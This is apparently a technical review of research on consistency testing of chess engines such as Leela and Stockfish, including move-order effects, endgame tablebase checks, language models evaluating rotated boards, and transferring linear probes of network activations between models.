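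Stockfish's failures on these boards were also more often large than Leela's. Of the boards on which Stockfish with its network exceeded 0.05, about a quarter also exceeded 0.5, compared with about 1 in 220 for Leela. This difference would be expected if Stockfish evaluated many of the boards at or near 0, 1 or −1. It also means that which engine failed more often depends on the threshold. Leela failed nearly three times as often as Stockfish above 0.05, but only one-sixth as often above 0.25.

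### The rerun with equal nodes

Stockfish was generally more consistent when it used the formula than when it used the network, except on the forced-move check at low thresholds. To test whether the larger search was the reason, Fluri and colleagues reran the formula version with 81,000 nodes on 100,000 game positions and 50,000 pawnless boards.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this reduction. The description of the setup twice gives the original limit as about 4.1 million nodes, but the passage on the rerun gives it as 1.4 million. The higher figure is probably correct, since one of the researchers also mentioned 4 million in an online discussion. In that case, the rerun used about one-fiftieth as many nodes, rather than about one-seventeenth. The discrepancy does not affect the rates.

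Failures on rotated or reflected boards rose from 3.7% to 25.9% with the smaller search. The sample was large enough to measure this rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase.

Stockfish with the formula and 81,000 nodes is weaker than Leela, but it can reach Leela's strength either by switching to the network or by searching about 50 times as many nodes. The next table uses the rerun to compare how each change affects the violations.

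| Check and threshold | Formula, 81,000 nodes | Switch to the network, 81,000 nodes | Keep the formula, 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move, 0.05 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Recommended move, 0.05 | 23.2% | 25.6% | 17.0% |
| Side-swapping, 0.05 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| Rotated or reflected board, 0.05 | 25.9% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Forced move, 0.25 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Recommended move, 0.25 | 4.4% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
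| Side-swapping, 0.25 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Rotated or reflected board, 0.25 | 12.4% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

More search gave the lower violation rate in seven of the eight rows. On recommended moves and side-swapping, the better evaluation barely changed the violation rate or slightly increased it, although it made the engine much stronger. The table mostly supports the researchers' cautious conclusion that search matters more for consistency than evaluation does.

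That caution is right, because the network did help on the other two checks. On rotated or reflected boards, it removed about 70% of the violations at both thresholds, and on forced moves at the 0.05 threshold, it helped more than the extra search did. For some rules, then, the evaluation matters as well as the number of nodes.

Scale is also a problem within Stockfish. The same function converted the scores of both versions, but the developers fit it to Stockfish's normal games, which used the network, so a score of 100 centipawns from the formula may not have meant a 50% chance of winning. Comparing the formula's two columns is safer because they differ only in the amount of search.

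### Conclusions that the results support

The method works on more than one engine, in the limited sense that it runs and finds violations. All four checks found evaluations more than 0.25 apart in Leela and in both versions of Stockfish. Three of the checks used positions from real games.

The results do not show which engine is more consistent. Leela had the lowest rate on every check at the 0.25 threshold, but Stockfish's scale exaggerates the difference between a slight and a decisive advantage, which is what a high threshold picks out. At 0.05, the order depends on the check. Averaging the four checks would not settle the question, because the result would depend on which checks the researcher chose. Leela would look worse with two more checks about pawnless boards and better with two more about swapping sides.

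Fluri and colleagues also concluded that differently designed engines vary in consistency, and that better-performing engines are not necessarily more consistent. The best evidence is the comparison between the two versions of Stockfish, which were equally strong and used the same conversion but failed the side-swapping check at rates of 25.0% and 16.4%. The comparison between Leela and Stockfish is weaker evidence because the scales differ.

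One result has been shown only for Leela, because the Stockfish experiments did not include the genetic algorithm that searches for large violations. The algorithm needs only an engine's evaluations, so it would run on Stockfish unchanged, but whether it would find many more violations there is unknown.

### Objections from a chess player

A chess player who discussed the paper with the researchers online doubted that the tested version of Leela was superhuman. The player argued that Leela's evaluations become accurate only with enough search, and that the paper used between 1 and a few thousand nodes. In one of the paper's side-swapping examples, the player's own copy of Leela found the winning move in both positions after about 12,000 nodes, which took only a few seconds.

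The researchers replied that an outside test had rated a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. No human has reached 2900. Contributors to Leela had also told them that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the reader agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with several hundred nodes, though probably not with one.

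This settles whether the tested engine was strong, but the point about the 12,000 nodes still shows that at least one of the printed examples came from a search that stopped too early. The researchers had not claimed otherwise, and they found that violations became rarer with more search. This matters for the cross-system check because Leela and Stockfish both had a node limit and may have failed for the same uninteresting reason.

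The reader's second objection was that the positions might be unnatural, because Leela learned from games and some of the generated boards could hardly arise in a game. The researchers answered that only the board-transformation check used generated positions, and that the results for different amounts of search, which the reader had asked about, came entirely from master-level games.

The objection is still reasonable for that one check, on which Leela did worst at the 0.05 threshold. But a network's lack of training on such boards cannot be the whole explanation, because Stockfish's formula, which human experts designed by hand, failed on even more of them with 81,000 nodes. A researcher could test the objection by collecting the few pawnless positions that occur in real games and comparing Leela's violation rate on them with its rate on generated boards that have the same pieces.

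The reader also tried one of the pawnless examples and could not reproduce the failure, as their copy of Leela quickly preferred the right move and evaluated it highly. The researchers replied that a pair of positions that fails in one version may not fail in another, but that they expected the overall results to be similar. Anyone repeating the study on a new version should therefore compare violation rates on a large sample, because one example that no longer fails is weak evidence about the rest.

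### Later tests and current engines

Nobody appears to have published results from the same four checks on the current versions of both engines. Martin and colleagues reran similar checks on Stockfish 15 and 16 and found that changing only the version made little difference, but they did not test Leela.

Most recently, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the checks to language models. In *A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation*, they asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate positions in centipawns. In one test, they rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees. Even the best model evaluated the original and rotated positions within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The models often called the rotated positions illegal, although all were legal.

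The researchers used Stockfish 16.1 as a reference and kept a pair only if Stockfish's own two evaluations were within 80 centipawns. This makes a large disagreement more likely to be the language model's error. However, the test cannot measure how often Stockfish itself fails, because the researchers removed those cases in advance. The remaining positions may also be easier than average.

Refusals mattered a great deal. Depending on the model, between 32 and 366 of the 500 rotated pairs received two ordinary scores. An average difference over those pairs leaves out most of the failures for some models and gives a misleading ranking of the six, so Hu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of all pairs that were consistent. The same problem can arise with chess engines. Stockfish 19 stops with an error message when it receives an invalid position, and a script that silently skipped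 such positions would leave the two engines with different samples.

Hu and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether consistency can rank systems. On the four other transformations they tested, ranking the six models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two were swapped. These models all answered the same prompt in the same unit, so the comparison is fairer than the one between Leela and Stockfish. But six models is a small sample, and the gaps between them were much larger than those between two top engines.

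Repeating the 2023 study exactly requires an old Stockfish release for one of the three versions, because the developers removed the handcrafted formula in July 2023. They had measured a loss of about two Elo points without it, in tests of 100,000 games each. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reproduces their results. The loss was small because the normal engine hardly depended on the formula by then. The equal-nodes experiment needs the formula, so it cannot be run on current versions.

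Stockfish's score conversion has also changed. Stockfish divides its internal score by a constant to get the number it displays, and the developers periodically adjust this constant so that 100 centipawns still means a 50% chance of winning. The constant was 361 shortly before version 15.1, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859* (2022). The developers raised it from 377 to 385 in January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026), and the September 2026 fit gave 304. An internal score of 361 would appear as 100 centipawns with a constant of 361, 94 with 385 and 119 with 304.

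The September change affects only the displayed scores and probabilities, according to Next Chess Move's copy of the commit message. Two versions of Stockfish that play the same moves could therefore have different violation rates only because one came out before the change and the other after. To compare versions, a researcher should recover the internal scores and convert each version's scores with a curve fitted to that version's game results at the node limit being tested.

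## Checking whether what the method finds is a real fault

A violation proves that an engine gave at least one wrong evaluation, but its developers may still have nothing to repair. Two groups of researchers ran nearly the same tests on Stockfish and disagreed about whether the violations were faults. *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, 2023) reported clear deviations on every rule tested and presented its tool as a way to identify issues in the engine. Martin and colleagues repeated the study and called the behaviour "not a bug, but a feature" after tracing most of the deviations to the order in which Stockfish considers moves.

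### The original tests

Méndez and colleagues had Stockfish 15 evaluate more than 40,000 positions at a depth of 10. Three of their rules compared each position with an equivalent one, made by swapping the two sides, reflecting the board from left to right or, if there were no pawns, reflecting it along a diagonal. Another rule used the engine's recommended move. The last replaced a piece with a stronger one, such as a bishop with a queen, and required that the evaluation not get worse. This rule has exceptions, because a queen can cause stalemate, which is a draw, where a bishop would not. A violation of it therefore does not strictly prove an error, but there were very few violations.

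The study used two thresholds together. If Stockfish gives two equivalent positions the scores *x* and *y* in centipawns, the pair passes when

|*x* − *y*| ≤ ε or |*x* − *y*| / (|*x*| + |*y*|) ≤ δ.

The side-swapped pair from the Magnus Carlsen game has scores of 66 and 217 centipawns at depth 20. The difference is 151, and dividing it by the sum of the scores gives a ratio of about 0.53. The pair therefore fails at the medium thresholds of ε = 25 for the difference and δ = 0.25 for the ratio. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100, which both mean an easy win, pass because their ratio is only about 0.05.

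### Three more engines with the same kind of search

Méndez and colleagues also ran their tool on Komodo, Houdini and Gull, and reported that it could easily analyse them. This is the weakest claim a second system can support. A stronger claim would depend on how these engines differ from Stockfish, and they differ less than one might expect from their names.

Gull, Komodo and Houdini are all alpha-beta engines. Gull uses principal variation search, the same variant as Stockfish, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Komodo and Houdini appear in the Rebel site's similarity report, which covered only alpha-beta engines. Komodo's developers have also released a version that uses Monte Carlo tree search, so a study that includes Komodo should state which version it tested.

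Some of the engines also share ancestors. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Gull*, Gull's programmer borrowed ideas and code from IvanHoe, an engine of the Ippolit family. Houdini descends partly from the same family, and Houdini 6 also derives from Stockfish itself.

If all four engines break the same rules, a recent programming error in Stockfish is an unlikely cause. Stockfish's neural network is also unlikely, because Houdini's last release came out in 2017, three years before Stockfish added the network. But an effect of alpha-beta search would appear in all four engines, so their agreement is not evidence against that cause. Testing Leela, which doesn't use alpha-beta search, would have been more informative than testing any of the three engines other than Stockfish.

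### Depth and positions have to be varied together

Martin and colleagues began with an exact reproduction. The original code needed no changes except to the location of the Stockfish program, and two runs gave identical results because Stockfish is deterministic on a single processor thread. They had to filter out randomly generated positions that were illegal for subtle reasons, such as both kings being in check. Stockfish sometimes crashed on these and sometimes evaluated them anyway.

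Deeper search did not remove many of the violations on the original positions, although they had expected it to. When Stockfish searched to a depth of 15 or 20, violations of the side-swapping rule rose by 6.9 percentage points on average across the thresholds, and those of the recommended-move rule rose by 5.9. Violations of the two reflection rules fell by less than 2 points.

Next, they kept only the roughly 600 positions from real games. At depth 10, this hardly changed the average either, because large violations became rarer and small ones more common. Only the two changes together made a substantial difference.

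| Side-swapping rule, average change across thresholds | Depth 10 | Deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| All original positions | Starting point | +6.9 points |
| Real games only | About 0 | −7.7 points |

A researcher who had tried the two changes separately would have concluded that neither mattered much. One likely reason for the increase in the top row is that many random positions are heavily one-sided. A deeper search is more likely to find a forced checkmate in such a position, and if it finds the mate in only one of two equivalent positions, their scores differ greatly.

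The 21,000 Lichess positions were taken at moves 10, 20, 30 and 40 of games between players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, Stockfish broke the left-right reflection rule on 3.4% of them, averaged over the thresholds. Switching to Stockfish 16 while keeping the original positions and depth lowered the rate by 0.9 percentage points for reflection and 3.7 for side-swapping.

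Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. For every position, they found a depth beyond which no more violations occurred. This does not show that deeper search eliminates violations. First, any search that stops has a last violation, and a longer search might produce another. In the Carlsen position, for example, the two evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, then disagreed at depths 20, 22 and 24. Second, even if none of the 200 positions would ever fail again, the rate of lasting violations among realistic positions could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, which is far above the rates at which Fluri and colleagues found Leela's worst errors.

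### How the order of moves changes a score

Before Stockfish searches a position, it lists the legal moves. If it lists them from left to right across the board, a pawn move on the c-file comes before one on the f-file. Reflecting the board swaps these files, so Stockfish would then consider the same two moves in the opposite order.

In plain alpha-beta search, the order in which moves are searched affects only the speed. Heath and Allum (1997) note in *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* that this search has been proved to always return the same move as a full search of the tree. But Stockfish also uses forward pruning and reduction, as Sadmine, Husna and Müller describe in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*. It discards some unpromising moves and searches others less deeply, so it can miss something important.

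In a small invented tree, White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Score right after the move | Scores after Black's two replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.40 |

Black chooses the reply with the lower score, so A is worth 0.20 and B is worth 0.40. White would therefore choose B, and the correct score for the position within this tree is 0.40. Plain alpha-beta search finds this score whichever move it searches first. If it starts with B, it can stop searching A as soon as it reaches the reply that leads to 0.20.

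With a simple reduction added, the engine searches the first move on its list fully but scores the second move without looking at Black's replies. It searches the second move fully only if this quick score beats the best result so far.

- With A first, the engine finds that A is worth 0.20. The quick score for B is 0.10, so it drops B and scores the position at 0.20.
- With B first, it finds that B is worth 0.40. The quick score for A is 0.30, so it drops A and scores the position at 0.40.

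If the engine searches A first on the original board and B first on the reflected board, its two evaluations differ by 0.20, even though the code works as intended. If the engine then searches one move deeper, and its quick search of B now includes Black's replies, it finds that B scores 0.40 and searches the move fully. The violation disappears, unless the engine misses a move in the same way further down the tree. A pair can therefore pass at one depth, fail at the next and then pass again.

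### Fixing the order

Méndez and colleagues suspected that move order caused the differences in evaluation, but had no evidence for it. Martin and colleagues tested the idea with two modified versions of Stockfish. The first sorted the legal moves by their internal number. The second undid the reflection or side-swap before sorting, so that corresponding moves took the same place in both lists. They ran the first version on the original position and the second on the transformed one, then counted how many of the differences disappeared completely.

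| Positions | Depth | Side-swapping: differences removed | Left-right reflection: differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess | 10 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess | 20 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

For random positions at depth 10, this is strong evidence that move order caused the differences. Stockfish's neural network is very unlikely to have caused them, because if it scored reflected positions differently, sorting the moves would not have made the evaluations exactly equal so often.

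The evidence is weaker in the other rows. Martin and colleagues write that move order accounts for nearly all discrepancies at depth 10, but on Lichess positions about a third of the differences remained after they matched the order. At depth 20, almost all of the differences remained, though many were small. When the researchers counted a difference as explained if matching the order brought it below 0.4 pawns, rather than exactly to zero, the share explained at depth 20 rose to around 50% for both sets.

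Very large differences occurred in over 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions at depth 20. In all cases, Stockfish had found a forced mate in one position but not in its equivalent. Matching the order reduced about 45% of these differences in the random set, and 60% in the Lichess set, to less than 0.4 pawns. The researchers say they cannot explain the rest, which make up about 2% of the random positions and 0.2% of the Lichess positions. A manual check of some of them suggested that one side was usually winning by a wide margin, in which case the exact score matters little.

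The fix works less well at depth 20, possibly because a longer search builds up more information about which moves worked earlier, and this information also influences the order. Martin and colleagues warn that changing the order without also changing these heuristics can even increase the differences.

As a control, the researcher could also sort the moves by internal number for both positions without undoing the transformation. Corresponding moves would then still take different places in the two lists. If this removed as many differences as the matched order did, the explanation would be wrong. It would also help to shuffle the move list for a single position, with no reflection or side-swap. If that position's evaluation varied as much as the evaluations of two equivalent positions do, the check would mainly be measuring how sensitive Stockfish is to move order.

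Matching the order makes the two scores agree, but they may still be wrong. In the small tree, an engine that considered A first on both boards would score both at 0.20, so the pair would pass even though both scores were wrong. A developer could therefore make Stockfish pass these checks without improving any of its evaluations.

### Is a wrong evaluation a fault?

Martin and colleagues argue that a wrong score at a shallow depth is not a defect worth repairing, although nobody in this dispute claims that the conflicting evaluations are both correct. They say an engine is meant to reach a good evaluation by the end of its search and has to start with moves in some arbitrary order. Forcing the same order on equivalent positions would, in their view, slow the engine without making it play better.

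Their view has a good argument behind it. Stockfish's evaluation of a position normally changes as it searches deeper. If the score moves from 0.3 to 0.5 pawns from one depth to the next, at least one of the two scores was wrong, but no one reports this as a bug. The order-related violations are errors of the same kind, and the reflection only makes them visible at a single depth.

The researchers also interviewed four chess players, including two grandmasters. All four considered a depth of 10 too shallow for any purpose. For serious preparation, one called a depth of 30 "really the minimum". They found it harder to say how large an error had to be before it mattered. In a quiet opening, an error of 0.3 pawns can be significant. One player could accept a loss of 5 pawns in a chaotic position if a human would struggle to find the right moves.

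But the interviews also give a reason to take some violations seriously. One player used the analysis on Chess.com, which they said ran Stockfish at depth 18, and others used similar websites. The Carlsen position failed at depth 20. At that depth, a player would have seen one side rated as slightly better in the original position and the same side rated as winning in the side-swapped version. The cause of the mistake doesn't matter to a user who stops the analysis there.

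Martin and colleagues also report no games between the normal and the modified Stockfish, so they base their claim that a fix would not improve its play on reasoning about the search. The researcher could test this claim directly by running games from positions where a violation occurred and comparing the results with those from similar positions that passed. If the engine scored no worse from the positions with violations, the violations would probably be harmless in play.

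Whether a finding counts as a real fault therefore depends on what the tester set out to find. Fluri and colleagues wanted to show that a superhuman engine makes wrong judgements, and a violation of an exact rule is enough to show that. Méndez and colleagues wanted to help find faults in Stockfish's code, but the later work suggests that their checks mostly found a normal effect of stopping the search early.

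### What this implies for Leela

Leela uses neither alpha-beta search nor its reductions. Its search follows the move with the highest total, so the order in which moves are listed should matter only when two totals are equal. The experiment with sorted moves therefore explains little about Leela's violations.

Leela more likely fails on rotated and reflected boards because its network evaluates different orientations of the same board differently. To test this, a researcher could run the network on all eight orientations of a pawnless position, map the move probabilities back to the original board, and average the results. The search would then receive the same information for every orientation. If the failures disappeared, the network's sensitivity to orientation would be the cause.

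The developers could try to repair such a sensitivity, for example by training the network on rotated boards, so the case for calling it a fault is stronger than it is for Stockfish's move order. However, boards without pawns are rare, and training on them might make the network somewhat weaker in ordinary positions.

The general argument about limited search applies to Leela too, since more search reduced its violations. But it isn't enough to dismiss all of them, because Martin and colleagues never tested Leela, and nobody has shown that its large violations disappear with enough nodes.

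### Endgames with known answers

*Endgame tablebases* list the correct result of every position in solved endgames, so researchers don't have to rely on consistency there. They have used these tablebases to test both engines.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on all non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. On 20.6 million four-piece positions, Leela's policy network alone made about 47,600 mistakes. With a search of 400 nodes, the same number as in the main consistency tests, Leela made 714, or about one in 29,000 positions. On three-piece positions, the search removed every mistake.

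Because the right answer is known, the researchers could also trace individual errors. In one position, moving the king to d3 or d5 wins, while moving it to c3 only draws. Leela's network gave the move to c3 a value of 0.91 and the move to d3 only 0.85. This misjudgement led the search to choose c3 until it had examined about 12,000 nodes, when it switched to a winning move. A consistency check might have missed this error, because Leela could have given a reflected version of the board the same wrong value.

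Sadmine and colleagues compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1, the version that Fluri and colleagues used. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. Which engine seemed better depended on the endgame, just as it depended on the test in the consistency checks. In winning positions, Leela erred less often than Stockfish when each side had a rook (0.23% compared with 1.63%), but more often when White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn (1.14% compared with 0.26%).

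The comparison has some problems:

- Stockfish's network scores positions and has no policy, so it is unclear how the researchers obtained a move without any search.
- They set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below full strength. If they used Stockfish's built-in strength limit, which makes the engine deliberately choose weaker moves, some of its mistakes were intentional.
- They repeated the test with 400 nodes on only four endgame sets, in all of which Leela had already done better. Leela stayed ahead, but 400 nodes is a much smaller search for Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues had needed 81,000 to match Leela's strength at 400.

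The results are more useful for locating faults than for ranking the engines. In the queen-and-rook endgame, Black's pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong and 57.5% of those it got right. Stockfish's error rate was therefore about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was safe. A researcher can use a pattern like this to start looking for a cause.

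Researchers could also use tablebases to measure how well consistency checks work. They would have an engine evaluate all eight orientations of many pawnless positions and compare each evaluation with the known result. Some errors would show up as disagreements between orientations, while others would affect all eight alike and escape the check. The share of errors caught would be the check's detection rate for the engine's natural mistakes, which cannot be measured with seeded faults. Haque and colleagues suggested studying symmetric endgame positions but did not do so, because they treated all versions of a position as one. The detection rate in such simple endgames might differ from the rate in the middlegame.

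### The same symmetries on language models

Hu and colleagues found that six language models nearly always failed on rotated boards, and also examined the reasons in the models' outputs. The cause of the failures appears to be quite different from move order.

The models received each position as a line of standard chess notation, which lists the pieces row by row, starting from Black's side of the board. Rotating the board puts most of White's pieces where the notation normally lists Black's. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions received no score, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of these answers the model called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 it wrote that one side had more than one king. Every position had one king of each colour, so the models had apparently misread the board before they began to evaluate it.

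Misreading may not explain every failure. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 of the 500 pairs, but the two scores were more than 300 centipawns apart in 352 of those pairs. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may read the notation better.

Describing the rotated boards in English could help show whether a model misreads the notation or misjudges the position. In another test, Hu and colleagues described ordinary positions this way, listing the square of every piece, but they did not try it with rotated boards. Depending on the model, 54% to 97% of the descriptions received a score within 300 centipawns of the score for the same position in notation. If a model failed on the rotated notation but scored an English description of the same board correctly, the problem would be in reading the notation.

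A test itself can also be wrong. In 223 of the study's 500 rotated pairs, a player had the right to castle on the original board but not on the rotated one, so the positions were not exactly equivalent. Hu and colleagues relied on Stockfish to confirm that the two positions' values were close.

Stockfish's own answers were not fully reliable either. For the forced-move positions, the researchers used its evaluations at depth 12 as a reference and found no forced mates. A later search to depth 18 found forced mates that affected 224 of the 2,179 answers it examined. If a language model had correctly reported one of these mates, the depth-12 reference would have marked its answer as a mistake. A tablebase would not have this problem, but it covers only positions with a few pieces.

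### From a violation to a diagnosis

In an invented example, a check flags 200 pairs of positions in an engine. The researcher tries to rule out one explanation at a time.

| Step | Pairs that drop out | Likely explanation for them |
|---|---|---|
| Check that each pair is legal and exactly equivalent | 10 | An error in the test, such as lost castling rights |
| Search ten times as long | 130 | The original search was too short |
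| Repeat the longer search with matched move order | 20 | The order determined which moves the search neglected |
| Remaining pairs | 40 | Unknown |

The researcher should rerun each flagged pair at several search depths, along with a sample of pairs that originally passed. Some pairs in that sample will fail with the longer search, and following only the flagged pairs would make extra search look more effective than it is.

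The 130 pairs in the second row still contain wrong evaluations at the original search limit. People who use the engine at that limit should know how often this happens, even if the developers have nothing to repair. The 40 remaining pairs are the best candidates for a real fault. The researcher can look for features these pairs share, such as a pawn under attack, and build similar positions with few enough pieces for a tablebase to show which evaluation is wrong.

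The second engine's errors need their own diagnosis. Matching move order is a sensible intervention for Stockfish, while averaging over orientations suits Leela, and a language model may need a different description of the board. If the causes differ, the check has found separate errors in the three systems rather than a shared fault.

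## Moving a probe of internal activity to another model

A consistency check uses only an engine's evaluations, so Fluri and colleagues could run theirs on Stockfish once they had converted its scores. A linear probe is harder to move because it is a list of weights, one for each activation in a particular layer of one network, and another network usually has a different number of layers and activations.

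### Why the weights do not carry over

Even two networks of the same size do not store information in the same places. The toy probe described earlier has weights 2 and −1, and turns the activations 0.6 and 0.3 into a score of 0.9. If the developers trained the same network again from a different random starting point, it might learn the same information with the two activations swapped, so the same sentence would produce 0.3 and 0.6. The old probe would then give that sentence a score of 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. Real networks also mix information across thousands of activations, so reordering them would not be enough to fix the probe.

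Changes much smaller than switching models can also make a probe perform worse. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, report that they sometimes accidentally loaded the same model at a different numerical precision from the one used to train the probe. This lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

The layers of two models also do not correspond one to one. The tenth layer of one model may do work that another model divides between its eighth and fourteenth layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) therefore links each layer to several layers of the other model.

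To use a probe from model A on model B, a researcher needs a map between their activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), both models read the same neutral text, and a regression then learns to predict A's activations from B's. The text has no labels for the property that the probe detects. If *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations, *M* the fitted matrix and *b* a constant, then

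*h*_A ≈ *M* *h*_B + *b*.

A probe with weights *w* on model A therefore becomes a probe on model B:

*w* · *h*_A ≈ (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*_B + *w* · *b*.

Suppose A has two activations and B has three, and the regression gives *a*₁ ≈ 0.5*b*₁ + *b*₃ and *a*₂ ≈ *b*₂. The toy probe 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ becomes *b*₁ − *b*₂ + 2*b*₃, so its weights on B are 1, −1 and 2. The last term in the formula, *w* · *b*, shifts every score equally, so it matters only for the threshold.

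### Refitting, transfer and reading another model's text

Researchers use three procedures to test a probe on a second model, and each answers a different question.

| Procedure | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Trains a new probe on the second model by the same recipe | Does the recipe work elsewhere? |
| Transfer | Applies the first model's trained probe to the second model, through a map fitted without labels | Do the two models encode the property alike? |
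| Reading another model's text | Gives one model's text to the other and probes the reader's activations | Does the signal lie in the text? |

Refitting can succeed even if the two models represent the property in completely different ways, because the new probe learns new weights. Refitting needs labelled examples for the second model, and these may differ from those used for the first, since the models may not have learned the same facts.

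Transferring the probe is a stricter test. If it succeeds, the map between the models connects the first model's direction for the property to one that also works in the second. If it fails, the models may encode the property differently, or the map may be poor.

In the third procedure, the reader did not write the text and has no access to the writer's activations. If a probe on the reader detects the writer's errors nearly as well as a probe on the writer does, the signal cannot depend on anything private to the writer. If the reader's probe does much worse, the writer's activations may contain information that is not in the text, or the reader may lack the information needed to recognise the errors.

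### Chess concepts in AlphaZero and Stockfish

Board games were a convenient early setting for this work because a program can label positions for any engine. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) defined a concept as any function of the position, such as whether a player has two bishops. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8's handcrafted formula, including its scores for king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more.

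AlphaZero's network had 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. For every layer, the researchers trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They scored each numerical concept with

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the concept's value in a position, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average value. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. From the tenth layer on, probes predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an *r*² above 0.75.

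Two controls made such results easier to interpret. Probes trained on the raw board showed how much of a concept could be predicted from the input alone, and probes trained to predict random numbers showed whether a probe could fit even meaningless targets. McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero a second time and refitted the probes, with very similar results. Retraining changes almost nothing about the system, so this check rules out only an accident of one training run.

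When one engine's formula is used to label another engine's positions, some of the probe's errors may reflect differences between the engines. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish 8's score. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction favoured White more than the score did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows the exchange to the end, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them. McGrath and colleagues therefore read these errors as a "difference of opinion" between the engines. The 2025 study of Leela's network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, also used Stockfish 8's concepts, but only as readable descriptions of positions, so the formula's playing strength did not matter. *Evaluation Beyond Task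 Performance* (2022), a similar study of an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex, also tested whether the program's play reflected the concepts the researchers had found.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied the approach to Stockfish 14.1's neural network. They sampled 100,000 positions from Leela's data and trained probes on the network's input and first hidden layer. They did not probe deeper layers because the network then splits into eight branches, and the number of pieces remaining determines which one it uses.

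Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. For "winnable", which adjusts the score in endings that are hard to win, the accuracy was more than four times as high. King safety remained hard to predict. A separate analysis of the network's evaluations found that a weighted sum of all the handcrafted concepts explained less than half of their variation. King safety accounted for 0.086 of the variation in the handcrafted formula's scores, but only 0.019 in the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson think the network assesses king safety in another way, since it evaluated many attacks on the king better than the formula did. A low score after refitting can therefore mean that the label reflects how the first system's designers understood the concept.

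The probing method works on both engines, but the scores do not show which network represents chess concepts better, because the two studies used different positions, different versions of Stockfish for their labels and different penalties on the probes' weights. Stockfish's developers also train on Leela's data, so the probed network may have seen some of the positions before.

A high probe score does not prove that the network relies on a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained Stockfish 15.1's network six times, each time leaving out the positions that showed one concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against the normal one. Without positions in which only one player had two bishops, the engine lost about 22 Elo points. Without the equivalent positions for two knights, it lost only 10, although probes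 detected both concepts almost equally well. Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated with the loss in strength at 0.69, but with so few concepts the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96.

The same study shows that a linear probe can miss information that is present. The researchers trained a small network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, the linear probe got worse at detecting a queen in the compressed numbers, even though the rebuilt position showed the queen correctly. A small neural network used as a probe did not have this problem. If a linear probe works on a large network but fails on a compact one such as Stockfish's, a researcher should try a more flexible probe before concluding that the concept is absent.

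### From transformers to recurrent networks

Nearly all work on probing language models uses transformers, which can look back at every earlier word of a text. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists methods that work beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) refitted three methods on recurrent networks. Their best comparison was between Mamba 2.8b, a recurrent network, and BTLM-3b, a transformer of about the same size. Both were trained on the same corpus, SlimPajama, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the architecture than it would be for most pairs of models.

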